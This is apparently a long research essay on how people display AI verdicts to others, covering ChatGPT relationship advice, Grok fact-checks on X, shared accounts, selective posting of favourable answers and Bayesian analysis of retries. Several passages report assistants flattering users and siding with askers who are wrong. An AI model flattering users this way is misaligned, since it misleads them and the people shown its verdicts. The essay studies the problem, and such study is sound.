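In The Irish Times' advice column *It’s like my husband has got himself an AI therapist* (2026), a wife writes that she feels "very judged by AI" and suspects that her husband loves hearing that he is in the right. Harrison Dupré recounts that Geoffrey Hinton's girlfriend had ChatGPT explain how badly he had behaved and gave him the result when she broke up with him. Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, didn't think he had behaved badly, so it did not upset him much.

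The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest why showing someone an AI verdict might fail to persuade them. People trusted the AI less when it told them they were wrong than when it told them they were right, even though they had told the story themselves. A partner who reads a verdict based on someone else's story has more reason to distrust it. But critical answers also left people less sure of themselves than flattering ones. A partner who already doubts her own judgement might therefore give in even when she is right.

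How people react may depend largely on what the other person asked the AI to do. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), most participants saw it as a sign of effort when someone asked AI how to communicate with them, though a few found it insincere. One woman almost cried when she found out that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. All the participants had used AI this way themselves, which may have made them more forgiving. But the mother wanted to get closer to her daughter, and a screenshot declaring the daughter wrong would hardly have had the same effect.

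### When asking an AI helps

Consulting an assistant can keep a quarrel from getting worse. One user in Wang and Luppi's collection said that talking to ChatGPT about a partner's message "helped me settle down" before replying. The Week's *How AI chatbots are ending marriages* gives a more favourable example of the technology in the journalist Jessie Hewitson, who took her "marital niggles" to ChatGPT. The verdict does not always favour the user. When one woman uploaded the entire chat history of her relationship, the AI judged her boyfriend the better communicator. The upload included his messages as well as hers, which may have helped him.

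Without an AI assistant, some people would get no advice at all. Couples counselling costs money, and friends may be hostile or know the other party too well. Participants in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots, valued the immediate, discreet support chatbots gave them. One said that looking for affirmation as a trans man could be disheartening, and that he could meet transphobia even within the LGBTQ community. Others complained that chatbots were "too pro-me" or behaved like a "yes man".

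Outside support can matter a great deal to someone whose partner or family keeps insisting that nothing is wrong. A young woman in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* said that AI had helped her validate her feelings and then explain to relatives that she was "not making up anything". An assistant that always urged her to see the other side could have done harm. However, a manipulative partner can also describe himself as the victim, get a sympathetic answer, and show it to his partner as proof that she is the problem. The assistant has only the conversation as evidence, so it may not be able to tell a real victim from a manipulative partner.

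Some couples avoid this by sharing one assistant. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), couples who answered a chatbot's questions together often described it as a neutral facilitator, and one participant contrasted it with the bias of human go-betweens. Several couples asked it for relationship advice. Using separate assistants can have the opposite effect. Wang and Luppi cite research on couples in which each partner consulted their own assistant, until one said, "my AI says you've been a bad boyfriend".

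An AI verdict can be one-sided even when both people are present. The wife in the passenger seat could hear everything ChatGPT said about her and sometimes tried to interrupt, but the driver gave the prompts. Wang and Luppi describe another couple who turned on the same voice mode during a recurring argument about chores. They asked ChatGPT to "translate" each side to the other instead of judging between them, and the woman found it helpful because "neither of us had to be the bad guy".

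## What happens when the AI gives its verdict in public?

On the social network X, people can bring an AI into a public argument. Suppose a man posts that coffee stunts children's growth, and a woman replies "@grok is this true?" The tag prompts Grok, X's built-in chatbot, to post an answer under her question. Anyone who opens the thread can read the claim, the question and the verdict.

If she had asked ChatGPT in private, she could have read the answer first and posted a screenshot only if she liked it. On X, other people can see the answer as soon as she can. They can also see whether she asked a fair question, which a cropped screenshot would hide. The man can object to her wording or ask Grok a question of his own.

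She still has some control over what others see, though selective display is harder on X than with screenshots. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) looked for 41,735 of Grok's answers again after 48 hours and found that about 15 per cent had gone. A spot check of the missing answers found that in most cases the user's question had gone too. Deleting the question may be a way to get rid of the answer, though nobody has counted how many users did this because they disliked the verdict. X also has a button on each post that opens a separate chat with Grok, where she could try out her question before asking it in public.

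### Who asks Grok, and for what?

In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected a random sample of 169,137 questions to Grok, together with its answers, from the first 12 weeks after X introduced the feature in March 2025. A language model sorted the questions by purpose, and two research assistants checked 500 of them. Of the questions, 36.6 per cent asked for information, 17.8 per cent asked Grok to verify something, 12.5 per cent were part of a debate and 9.9 per cent were jokes.

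Most questions to Grok (79.8 per cent) were replies in existing threads, and users typically asked them about five hours after the thread began. By then few people were still reading. X displayed the median answer 44 times, and it got no likes, reposts or replies. Mei and colleagues found even smaller audiences later in 2025. Half of the answers they checked had 20 views or fewer after two days, while the posts that opened the threads had a median of 39,304 views.

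Bobek and colleagues also report that 76.8 per cent of users asked Grok only once. That figure is probably too high, because someone who asked ten times may appear only once in a random sample. Users who appeared more than once were debating in 18.6 per cent of their questions, compared with 10.3 per cent for the others.

Most people who tag Grok are not influencers. In Mei and colleagues' sample, half had 184 followers or fewer. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity, a rival chatbot that users could also tag. Republicans and Democrats both questioned posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats.

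Mei and colleagues looked more closely at what users expected of Grok. They collected about 500 English-language exchanges a day from August to November 2025, and a language model assigned Grok one of ten roles in each. Grok most often served as an "oracle" that supplied information (34.6 per cent of exchanges). It also served as an "advocate" that a user called on to support a view (19.4 per cent), an "adversary" that disagreed with a user (12.2 per cent) and a "truth arbiter" that decided whether a disputed claim was true (11.2 per cent).

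Grok acted as an adviser in only 0.6 per cent of the exchanges, so people seldom seem to ask it in public about the relationship troubles they take to ChatGPT. Some users did ask Grok to estimate their IQ from their posts, which is a public version of the portraits that ChatGPT users request.

### A referee for political arguments

*@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collects 182,707 threads from March to early October 2025, containing 1,098,394 posts by 241,386 users. Software sorted the threads into 1,112 topics. The largest were mostly political, such as Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. In one thread, a user asks which of three Nigerian politicians is best on "Competence, Capacity, and Credibility", and Grok gives Peter Obi a narrow edge.

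Migliarini and colleagues conclude that people often use Grok as an authoritative arbiter in polarising debates. The topics of the threads are only indirect evidence for this, since someone can ask a plain factual question about a war. They acknowledge that their way of collecting threads may favour controversial ones. The 11.2 per cent that Mei and colleagues counted as truth arbitration is a better guide to how often users want a ruling. Adding the advocate cases, in which users also wanted Grok to favour one side, raises the share to about 31 per cent.

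In one of the threads, two users argue in front of Grok about whether the Quran or Hindu scripture is more scientific. The first tags Grok and asks it to be "brutally honest" about the Quran's errors. Grok later suggests that the Quran may be slightly more scientific. The second user then posts a photo of a Hindu ritual and asks Grok for an answer he wants his opponent to read: "plz tell him your honest opinion about this picture".

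It is less clear how such arguments continue after Grok has answered. Migliarini and colleagues built each thread by starting from one of Grok's answers and working back through the posts above it, so a thread leaves out anything written after that answer. The most common thread length, three posts, therefore doesn't show that a verdict ends the discussion, because a claim, a question and Grok's answer already make three posts.

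Within the same thread, excluding the opening post, Grok's posts drew 37.5 per cent fewer replies and 8.3 per cent fewer likes than posts by people. Grok may have drawn fewer replies because some of its verdicts settled the matter, or because people saw little point in answering a chatbot.

### What Grok decides

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied only requests for verdicts. They took a 10 per cent random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained a phrase such as "is this true" or "fact-check this", which gave them 47,899 requests. After they excluded requests about deleted posts and about posts that were themselves replies, 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts remained. By early 2026, Grok usually answered in about a minute.

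The language model Claude read Grok's answers and recorded the verdicts. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4 per cent true. A user who tags Grok in the hope of exposing a falsehood therefore risks having Grok call the post true. Among all the posts Grok answered, it gave a mixed verdict on 20 per cent and declined to judge about 2 per cent.

Most answers gave readers little help in checking them. Only 30.4 per cent named a source or included a link, while 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8 per cent offered no support.

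Renault and colleagues compared Grok's verdicts on 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time, while they agreed with one another 64 per cent of the time. According to Wack and Warren, these figures were 57.9 and 59.3 per cent in a later version of the study with 188 posts. In the later version, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers almost as often as they agreed with one another, but they often disagreed, and readers can't see that from a single confident reply under a post.

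### Grok compared with Community Notes

Grok's answers appear on X without anyone's approval, unlike the notes in X's older system for public corrections, Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and others rate the notes. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Indicator's *Community fact checking on X survived Elon Musk* reports that roughly 90 per cent of notes never appear.

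As a result, Grok covers far more posts than volunteers' notes do. Bobek and colleagues looked at 69,157 posts where someone had asked Grok a question of any kind. Volunteers had written a note on 4.9 per cent of them, and X displayed one on 0.9 per cent. Wack and Warren, who counted only posts where someone had asked for a fact-check, found notes on 15.6 per cent and displayed notes on 3.3 per cent.

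Grok is also faster than the notes. In the sample from spring 2025, the first helpful note came a median of 21 hours after the post. On 85.7 per cent of the posts that eventually got one, users had called Grok before the note was visible. In early 2026, displayed notes appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok.

Notes are more visible than Grok's answers. X shows a note directly on the post, where everyone who sees the post afterwards can see it, while Grok's answer appears among the replies. In the study by Bobek and colleagues, posts with helpful notes averaged 4.2 million impressions, though many of those views must have come before the note.

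Unlike Community Notes, Grok can publicly confirm that a post is right. If the man's claim about coffee were correct, Grok could confirm it in front of the woman who doubted it. Community Notes volunteers may write a note saying that a post is not misleading, but X's rules prevent such notes from appearing on the post. Volunteers wrote 2,981 of them on the posts that Wack and Warren studied.

The two systems sometimes contradict each other. X displayed critical notes on 152 posts that Grok had judged true. More than half of those notes called the post's central claim false, and many of the others objected to the post's framing or to missing context.

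Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator's *Grok is this true* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project later activity in Community Notes. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell short of the projection. Bobek and colleagues see the systems as complementary, partly because posts that attracted more questions to Grok were no more or less likely to get a helpful note. These findings can both be true, since the first concerns volunteers' total activity and the second concerns which posts they correct, but neither proves that Grok caused the decline.

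X has since begun to combine the two. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* describes a feature from February 2026 in which Grok drafts a note and volunteers improve it through ratings and suggestions.

### Does Grok shield the person who asks?

The woman in the coffee example could have written "That's false" herself. In the experiments with recruiters and agents, praise was more acceptable when it came from a spokesman. A spokesman might also help someone who wants to contradict a stranger.

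*Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 100 corrections of false claims on five topics, including vaccines, climate change and election fraud. Users wrote 50 of the corrections themselves and involved Grok in the other 50. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections (72 per cent) had drawn at least one personal attack on the user, compared with none of the 50 Grok corrections.

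Chance does not plausibly explain a gap this large. Even if 6 per cent of all Grok corrections drew attacks, fewer than one in 20 random samples of 50 corrections would include none that did. But users chose whether to involve Grok, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that affect how people respond.

Grok corrections are probably gentler in tone than corrections users write themselves. Caramancion counted a reply as a Grok correction even if the user had only asked Grok whether the claim was true, which accuses nobody. Someone who writes their own correction may call the other person a liar. The result may therefore show that people respond more kindly to questions than to accusations, whether or not an AI is involved.

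How the corrections were selected may also have widened the gap. Caramancion included only corrections that had received at least one reply. A human correction usually met this condition only if another person had responded, so corrections that people ignored were left out. When someone asked Grok a question, Grok's own answer could have met it. Some of the 50 Grok corrections may therefore have received no rude replies simply because no person replied.

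People may also have insulted Grok instead of the user. Caramancion counted only attacks on the person who made the correction, and Mei and colleagues found criticism of Grok in 7.9 per cent of exchanges. This would still benefit the user, but it would not make the conversation more civil. Grok also does not always keep people from attacking each other. In the thread about Nigerian politicians, another user wrote, "You are an enemy to this nation."

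Caramancion accepts that the study cannot establish a cause. An experiment could test for one by recruiting people willing to correct a post and randomly assigning each to ask Grok or to state the same facts themselves in the same tone. For now, a protective effect is plausible, but its size is unknown.

### Information or a public win?

People who tag Grok may want to know the answer, or they may want others to see them win an argument. The public setting seems to suggest the second motive, because anyone who only wanted information could press the button for a separate chat. But some users may not know about the button, others may tag Grok out of habit, and some may want other readers to have the answer too.

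How people phrase their requests is better evidence. Mei and colleagues describe users who began with "isn't it the case that" or "am I not right that", which invites agreement. Two users seem to have had enough information already. One asked Grok to explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together", and then asked how it applied to people mentioned in a book of birthday messages to Jeffrey Epstein. The other repeatedly asked for ten more names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of Covid-19.

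Users also sought support for their arguments more often deep in a thread than when they started one by asking Grok a question. Grok acted as an advocate in 31.4 per cent of exchanges with one group of users whose profiles centred on political conflict, compared with 19.4 per cent overall. Both patterns are consistent with people using Grok to back their side of a dispute, although long threads and political disputes also contain more claims worth checking.

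The small audiences are compatible with this reading. A user may need only the opponent and a few onlookers to win an argument in public, and 44 impressions are enough for that. Users also can't know in advance how many people will see the answer.

Still, more than half of the questions in the study by Bobek and colleagues asked for information or verification. Wack and Warren had Claude judge whether each request was sincere, based only on the question and the post above it. Claude classed 24.4 per cent of all requests as rhetorical or not really asking for verification. In the final sample, which excluded deleted posts and replies, the share was about 14 per cent. Most requests therefore looked sincere, but "is this true?" reads the same from a puzzled reader as from someone who is sure of the answer and wants Grok to say it.

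Human readers struggle with this distinction too. When Mei and colleagues coded exchanges by hand, they often disagreed about whether a user wanted information or something to use against an opponent. Their figure of 19.4 per cent is therefore only a rough estimate of how many people use Grok to support their own side. It may include users who sincerely wanted to test their beliefs, and miss others who hid a hostile purpose behind a neutral question.

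A person can also have both motives. The woman may doubt the claim about coffee and also hope that Grok will embarrass the man who made it. Or she may want to avoid an insult, as Caramancion suggests. None of these datasets can isolate the display motive, because they don't include users' private questions. X could come closer by comparing what people ask in public with what the same people ask through the button.

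### When the verdict goes against the person who asked

An unwelcome verdict is hard to identify because researchers need to know which answer the user hoped for. If the woman doubts the claim about coffee, "true" is unwelcome to her, but a friend of the man might ask the same question hoping to hear "true". Wack and Warren recorded the verdicts but did not observe whether users accepted them.

Some users reject Grok's answers. Mei and colleagues found that users debated Grok in 13.5 per cent of all exchanges, and in 78 per cent of the exchanges in which they criticised it. Some accused it of serving the mainstream media, and others of obeying Elon Musk, who controls X. In a thread collected by Migliarini and colleagues, a user asks how likely it is that a murdered man's wife was involved in his death. Grok finds no evidence and puts the chance at zero. The user asks whether Grok is lying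 and whether the answer is "programmed", then asks for statistics on how often people close to a victim commit the murder.

Mei and colleagues saw little sycophancy in the Grok exchanges they read, though they did not measure how often Grok gave in. Grok often defended its position with phrases such as "I stand by the facts", but it apologised when it recognised a mistake.

These debates probably make users look more stubborn than they are, because users who accept a verdict may not reply. The median answer received no replies, but users may have been persuaded, given up or never come back to read it.

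An experiment by Renault and colleagues suggests that AI verdicts can change minds. They showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 people in the US, whose beliefs became more accurate by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checking. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions divided along party lines. But the participants had not taken a side in public beforehand, and a user whose opponent is watching has more to lose by admitting a mistake.

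Researchers could test this more directly in public threads by noting which side a user had taken before tagging Grok, then comparing what the user did after favourable and unfavourable verdicts. If users deleted their questions more often when the verdict favoured their opponent, that would be good evidence that many of them wanted a verdict mainly to show other people.

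## Does an expected audience change what users ask for and keep?

When the student plans to post her score, she might ask about her essay instead of something more embarrassing, word the request differently, try more often, and keep or rate highly an answer she would otherwise have ignored. The first three changes affect what the assistant writes, while the last affects only what her friends see.

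To find out whether expecting an audience causes any of these changes, researchers need to compare users who expect one with users who don't. Most research on AI so far lacks the second group.

### Which questions people ask

The closest evidence comes from people who share an AI assistant account. ChatGPT and similar services display past conversations, so anyone who logs in can read what the others have asked. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 account sharers in Korea and interviewed 36. Most used ChatGPT, and they usually shared it with relatives, friends or coworkers. The researchers recruited survey participants through personal contacts, social media and university communities, so the sample may not represent account sharers in general.

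These users had good reason to expect an audience. Of the 36 people interviewed, 30 admitted opening someone else's conversations, although the rule survey respondents mentioned most often was not to do this.

Some therefore didn't ask questions they had considered. One participant thought it would be fun to have ChatGPT tell their fortune from their date of birth, but hesitated to enter personal details: "I think about asking, then stop myself." Another avoided personal worries and playful questions about personality types because siblings or acquaintances might see them. This participant said they would probably hold back on a private account too, so people may not know what they would have asked alone.

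Other users opened separate free accounts for a few private conversations. This is stronger evidence than a general feeling of restraint, because these users asked some questions only where others couldn't see them.

A small audience of friends may inhibit people more than a large anonymous one. One participant's friend suggested that four of them share an account, but the participant preferred to share with strangers because close friends made them "more self-conscious, almost shy".

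Strangers may also inhibit people, since users seldom ask Grok for personal advice in public. But that may be because Grok users want different things from ChatGPT users.

### How they word them

Participants in the study of shared accounts also said they wrote differently. One knew co-users could read every word and tried to use "more formal, polite language". A team leader who asked ChatGPT for English conversation practice sometimes changed the wording to make her English look better. She also deleted chats, partly because colleagues might conclude that she did nothing but work or didn't know something she should.

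Some participants deliberately left prompts where others would find them. "I think part of me actually wants others to see it," one said, hoping it might have a good influence on them. Song and colleagues interpret this as a way to express opinions, show knowledge or make one's presence felt.

It isn't always clear that a user had an audience in mind. After an argument, one participant asked the assistant something like "isn't she the one at fault?" The participant's girlfriend saw the message and asked why they had phrased it that way. Song and colleagues present this as an example of writing for an audience, but the participant doesn't say they meant her to read it.

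The same article cites an earlier study of chatbots in public places. People joked or showed off to the chatbot when friends were nearby, stayed formal in front of strangers, and were more direct when alone.

People who share an account can see each other's prompts, and a loaded question looks bad to others, so they have a reason to sound fair. The student's friends see only the answer she chose. This could lead her to ask loaded questions, which are more likely to produce an answer worth posting. The findings about shared accounts should therefore apply better to Grok, where the question is public, than to screenshots that crop it out, although some users on X openly ask leading questions.

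Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to that of someone who wants an answer to use in front of others. In *Ronaldo's a poser!*, 38 university-educated football fans debated online whether Lionel Messi or Cristiano Ronaldo was the better player. In each session, two opponents took turns posting on a small forum, then a third person joined and everyone could post freely. Participants could use ChatGPT as often as they liked but no other outside source. The researchers watched their screens, kept their ChatGPT records and interviewed them afterwards.

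Many participants found ChatGPT too neutral for a debate. They told it to act as a "professional debater" or a fan of Messi, and one wrote, "you are a Messi's hater". Another pasted in an opponent's post and told ChatGPT to "fight against the opinion below". These participants had picked a side before the session began, and they wanted arguments for it rather than ChatGPT's opinion on who was the better player.

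The fans worked ChatGPT's text into their own posts and did not present ChatGPT as an impartial judge, either. The student's 9 would lose its effect if her friends found out that she had told the assistant to act as her biggest fan.

### How often they try again

Some participants in the debates kept prompting ChatGPT because its answers weren't aggressive enough. One said his two opponents had "zero ball knowledge" and asked for a poem about them, with insulting jokes if ChatGPT's safeguards allowed them. ChatGPT's first poem had one opponent praising Ronaldo, though both supported Messi. The second version corrected this and mocked them for their "lack of ball mastery". Another asked several times for something harsher, was still dissatisfied, and added swear words herself.

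People evidently retry to get material they can use against others. But Zeng and colleagues had no group that discussed football with ChatGPT in private, so they can't tell whether the audience led to more retries. A devoted fan might press ChatGPT to take Ronaldo's side even in private. The participants also knew a researcher was watching their screen, which may have made them try harder or behave better.

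An audience that is waiting for a reply can even reduce the number of retries. The woman who added the swear words complained that prompting took so long it made her angry. After the third person joined, some participants used ChatGPT less to keep up with the discussion. The man who had asked for the poem began to write his own answers and used ChatGPT only to correct and format them. The student isn't under this pressure, since her friends don't know a score is coming.

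Experiments on persuasion suggest another reason why she might persist. In Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026), an AI tried to change participants' minds. Participants argued back less, and were persuaded more, when they thought they were talking to an AI than when they thought they were talking to a person. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but expect an AI's position to be fixed, so they don't bother to argue. Arguing makes people harder to persuade, because they come up with more reasons for what they already think.

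Participants argued with the AI more, and it lost some of its advantage, when the researchers told them it could be persuaded or gave them the explicit goal of persuading it. The student has a similar goal, to turn a 7 into a 9, and after one successful attempt she knows the assistant can be persuaded. If posting the score makes her care more about the 9, she may argue longer and take less notice of the assistant's reasons for the 7. This last step is a guess, because in these experiments the goal of persuading came from the researchers and not from an audience.

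### Which answers they keep and like

The debaters asked ChatGPT for better answers and also chose which of its answers to post. One Ronaldo supporter asked about both the Spanish league and the Champions League, Europe's main club competition, but posted only the Champions League figures. In those figures, Messi had 129 goals in 163 appearances and Ronaldo had 140 in 183. The supporter concluded from the totals that Ronaldo was better, although Messi had scored slightly more often, at about 0.79 goals per appearance to Ronaldo's 0.77.

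When ChatGPT disagreed with them, participants tended to ignore it and keep their own opinion. But some posts kept concessions to the other side that ChatGPT had suggested, such as one that called Messi "undeniably great" before arguing for Ronaldo. Conceding a point can make a person look fair, so these participants may have kept the concessions for their audience too.

This is direct evidence of selective display, but it doesn't show that the audience changed which answers people preferred. People also prefer agreement when they have nobody to show it to. Lee (2026) describes an experiment on this by Braden Hall and William Hart in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a post on a Korean blog that discloses using AI in its writing. They had 438 people choose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's views, another challenged them,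 and the third was a popular model without special instructions.

People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt that they had learned more, and they wrote longer, more developed replies. According to Lee, the ordinary and validating chatbots had similar effects on liking, enjoyment and engagement. The experiment did not test what people knew or whether they made better decisions. It also covered only one conversation, so people might come to value a challenging chatbot more over several months.

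Cheng and colleagues likewise found that people rated flattering answers higher and were more inclined to return for more. The student could therefore give the 9 a thumbs-up just because they enjoy being praised, without intending to show it to anyone.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, which did give people a reason to think about an audience. Its 83 participants discussed a social issue with a chatbot before discussing it with another person by text. The chatbot always supported their views, always opposed them, or stayed balanced. Participants tended to trust the opposing chatbot less, but those who had talked to it were more likely to change their opinions. Those who had talked to the supportive chatbot used more agreeable language with their human partner.

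The researchers assigned each participant a chatbot, and everyone went on to talk to a person, so this experiment can't show whether people choose a more supportive assistant when they expect an audience. It does show, as Tomaino's experiments do, that an AI that disagrees can still change people's minds, so a user might learn something from the rating of 7 even if they then post the 9.

An audience might also lead users to prefer an answer a little less flattering than the one they most enjoy reading. A perfect 10 might please the student in private but look ridiculous on her profile, where a 9 with one small criticism would be more believable. The popular portraits of users often include harmless faults, which would fit this idea.

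### What people share without AI

Older research on sharing varied the audience directly, but it studied posts, messages and photographs, so it is only an analogy for AI answers. In *Broadcasting and Narrowcasting* (2014), Alixandra Barasch and Jonah Berger compared people who communicated with one person with those who communicated with several. Those with a larger audience were more careful to avoid content that made them look bad, while those with one listener shared more that was useful to the listener. The student might similarly post the 9 to her followers but send the 7, with the assistant's criticisms, to a friend who could help her revise.

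Intending to share an experience can also affect people before they share it. Barasch, Gal Zauberman and Kristin Diehl tested this in two field studies and three laboratory studies, reported in *How the Intention to Share Can Undermine Enjoyment* (2018). People who took photographs to share with others enjoyed the experience less than people who took them for themselves, because they were more concerned about how they would come across. If planning to share a screenshot works the same way, the student may pay less attention to what the assistant tells her about her essay. But unlike a holiday, a conversation with an assistant is often a means to an end, so enjoyment may matter less.

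An audience's reactions can shape what people do next. In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021), William Brady and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Users who received more likes and retweets for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later, and two experiments with 240 people in total supported the idea that the feedback helped cause this. Users also adapted to their network's norms, and feedback made less difference in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common.

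By analogy, congratulations on the 9 could teach the student to look for high scores, and a feed full of other people's 9s could have the same effect even if nobody reacted to hers. However, Twitter users can write an outraged post whenever they like, while she depends on the assistant to give her a high score.

The photography experiments randomly assigned some people to take pictures for others and some to take them for themselves. None of the AI studies described here randomly assigned whether people intended to show an answer to others. The evidence is strongest that an audience changes what people ask about and how they word it, because people who share accounts say they held back or rephrased questions when others could read them. In the debates, people retried and selected answers to use against opponents. They plausibly would have done less of both in private, but the debates don't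 show this.

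## How much does a displayed verdict or score tell the person who sees it?

Suppose the student shows her cousin a screenshot in which an assistant takes her side against her sister, and he had no idea beforehand who was right. How much the verdict should change his mind depends on how much more often the assistant sides with people who are right than with people who are wrong, and on how many times the student asked.

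### A verdict after one try and after three

The figures in this example are illustrative. The assistant sides with an asker who is right 90 per cent of the time and with one who is wrong 50 per cent of the time. The 50 per cent is close to the rate that Cheng and colleagues measured on posts whose writers a forum had condemned. The cousin begins by giving the student a 50 per cent chance of being right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, is

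P(right | verdict) = P(verdict | right) × P(right) / [P(verdict | right) × P(right) + P(verdict | wrong) × P(wrong)].

If the student asked once, this gives

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 0.64.

The cousin should therefore move from 50 to 64 per cent. Now suppose that the student may ask up to three times and shows any answer in her favour. If she is right, the chance that she gets at least one is 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9 per cent. If she is wrong, it is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 per cent. Bayes' rule now gives

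(0.999 × 0.5) / (0.999 × 0.5 + 0.875 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53.

The screenshot looks the same in both cases, but if the user may have tried three times, it should change the cousin's estimate by only 3 points instead of 14.

This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, but answers to the same question are probably correlated, so a student who loses once is more likely to lose again. If the assistant always repeated its first verdict, retrying wouldn't help and the figure would still be 64 per cent. But the student can also reword her question after each loss. If this makes the assistant more likely to take her side even when she is wrong, 53 per cent may be too high.

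A cousin who knew the whole history could judge much better whether the student is right. If she lost twice and won on the third try, the chance of that sequence is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 per cent if she is right and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent if she is wrong, so he should give her only a 7 per cent chance of being right. If she won three times out of three, he should give her 85 per cent. Retrying produces useful evidence, but the student hides most of it when she shows only the win.

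### The best of several scores

Retrying also raises the best score a user can show. Suppose an assistant's scores for the same essay vary at random, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. On average, the best of five scores will be 0.8 points above the mean, and the best of ten will be 1.1 points above it.

Someone who knows the number of tries can correct for this. If the student posts a 9 and says it was the best of five, her friends can subtract 0.8 and estimate the essay's usual score at 8.2. This estimate is a little more reliable than a single score, because the best of five varies by about 0.5 points from one set of tries to the next, which is less than a single score varies.

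But the student kept trying until she got a 9, rather than deciding on five attempts in advance. Anyone patient enough to keep trying will end up posting a 9, so her friends could learn about the essay only from how many attempts she needed.

Her friends would also need to see her prompts. If the essay's usual score was 7, random variation alone would produce a 9 or higher about once in 470 tries. If she got a 9 after only a few attempts, the increase probably came from rewording the prompt, and her friends can't correct for that by counting her attempts.

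Statisticians face a similar problem when an AI agent analyses data in many ways and reports one result. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) corrects for it by rerunning the agent many times to estimate how much selection has exaggerated the finding. In one run, Claude declined to lead with its strongest result, explaining that it had looked at the data in about 30 ways and that picking the most impressive would exaggerate the evidence. A screenshot of that result alone would not have shown how many ways Claude had tried. The student's friends could use the same method if she gave them her prompt to run themselves.

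Seeing more screenshots doesn't help if people selected them all in the same way. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) models what happens to knowledge when researchers withhold studies that found no effect. The resulting bias doesn't depend on the number of studies, so doing more can't remove it. By the same logic, a thousand posted 9s can mislead viewers about the usual score as much as ten posted 9s do.

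The number of tries matters less when people can check the result. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described AI's results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Those unreported failures make it harder to judge how often AI succeeds, but they don't affect whether a proof is correct. Readers can't check an essay's score in the same way, because they have only the essay to judge it by.

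### When silence counts against the sender

The student's friends might try to learn from the scores that people don't post. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out when this is possible. Suppose that everyone in a class has asked for one score, that everyone knows this, and that nobody can fake a screenshot. Students with a 10 will post it. The rest of the class then knows that anyone who stays silent has a 9 or less, so students with a 9 will post too, to avoid being taken for the average of that group. Students with an 8 then have the same reason to post, and so on down the scale until only the lowest score stays hidden. Viewers can hold silence against people because they know that everyone has a score to show.

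Ronald Dye dropped that last assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In his model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so managers with bad news can stay silent without revealing it.

The same uncertainty protects people who ask an AI about a quarrel. Suppose the cousin sees no screenshot, and people who get a favourable verdict on their only try always show it. If he knows that the student asked, he can infer from her silence that the verdict went against her, and he should lower her chance of being right from 50 to 17 per cent. If he doesn't know whether she asked, he should lower it only to 49 per cent when one person in ten asks an AI about such quarrels, because she probably never asked, and to 42 per cent when half of people do. Silence may become more revealing as the habit spreads, although some people will always keep a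 favourable verdict to themselves out of tact. On X, by contrast, everyone can see that someone has asked Grok.

Even when viewers know that a sender has information, they may read too little into silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which a sender with private information could reveal it or keep quiet. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Unless they got repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what had been withheld. A VoxEU column on this research urged policymakers to help customers understand "the sound of silence". The student's friends have a harder task than these receivers, because they may not know that she has anything to reveal and will seldom find out what she held back.

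### When nearly every score is high

Scores can also become less informative when nobody hides any. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that buyers' average ratings of sellers had risen substantially over time in five online marketplaces. In one marketplace with detailed records, they attributed much of the rise to buyers giving higher ratings for the same experience, though better service could explain part of such a rise.

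Inflation makes a high score less informative. Suppose that half of all essays are good, and that an assistant gives at least a 9 to 90 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the others. An essay with such a score then has a 75 per cent chance of being good. If the assistant instead gives at least a 9 to 98 per cent of good essays and 90 per cent of the others, the chance falls to 52 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent chance for an essay whose score is unknown.

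When scores are inflated, low scores become rare but remain informative. In the generous version of the example, an essay that scores below 9 has only a 17 per cent chance of being good. A marketplace shows buyers the low ratings along with the high ones. Someone who posts AI scores can leave out the low ones, which removes the part of the scale that still distinguishes good work from bad.

### How far people trust an AI's judgement

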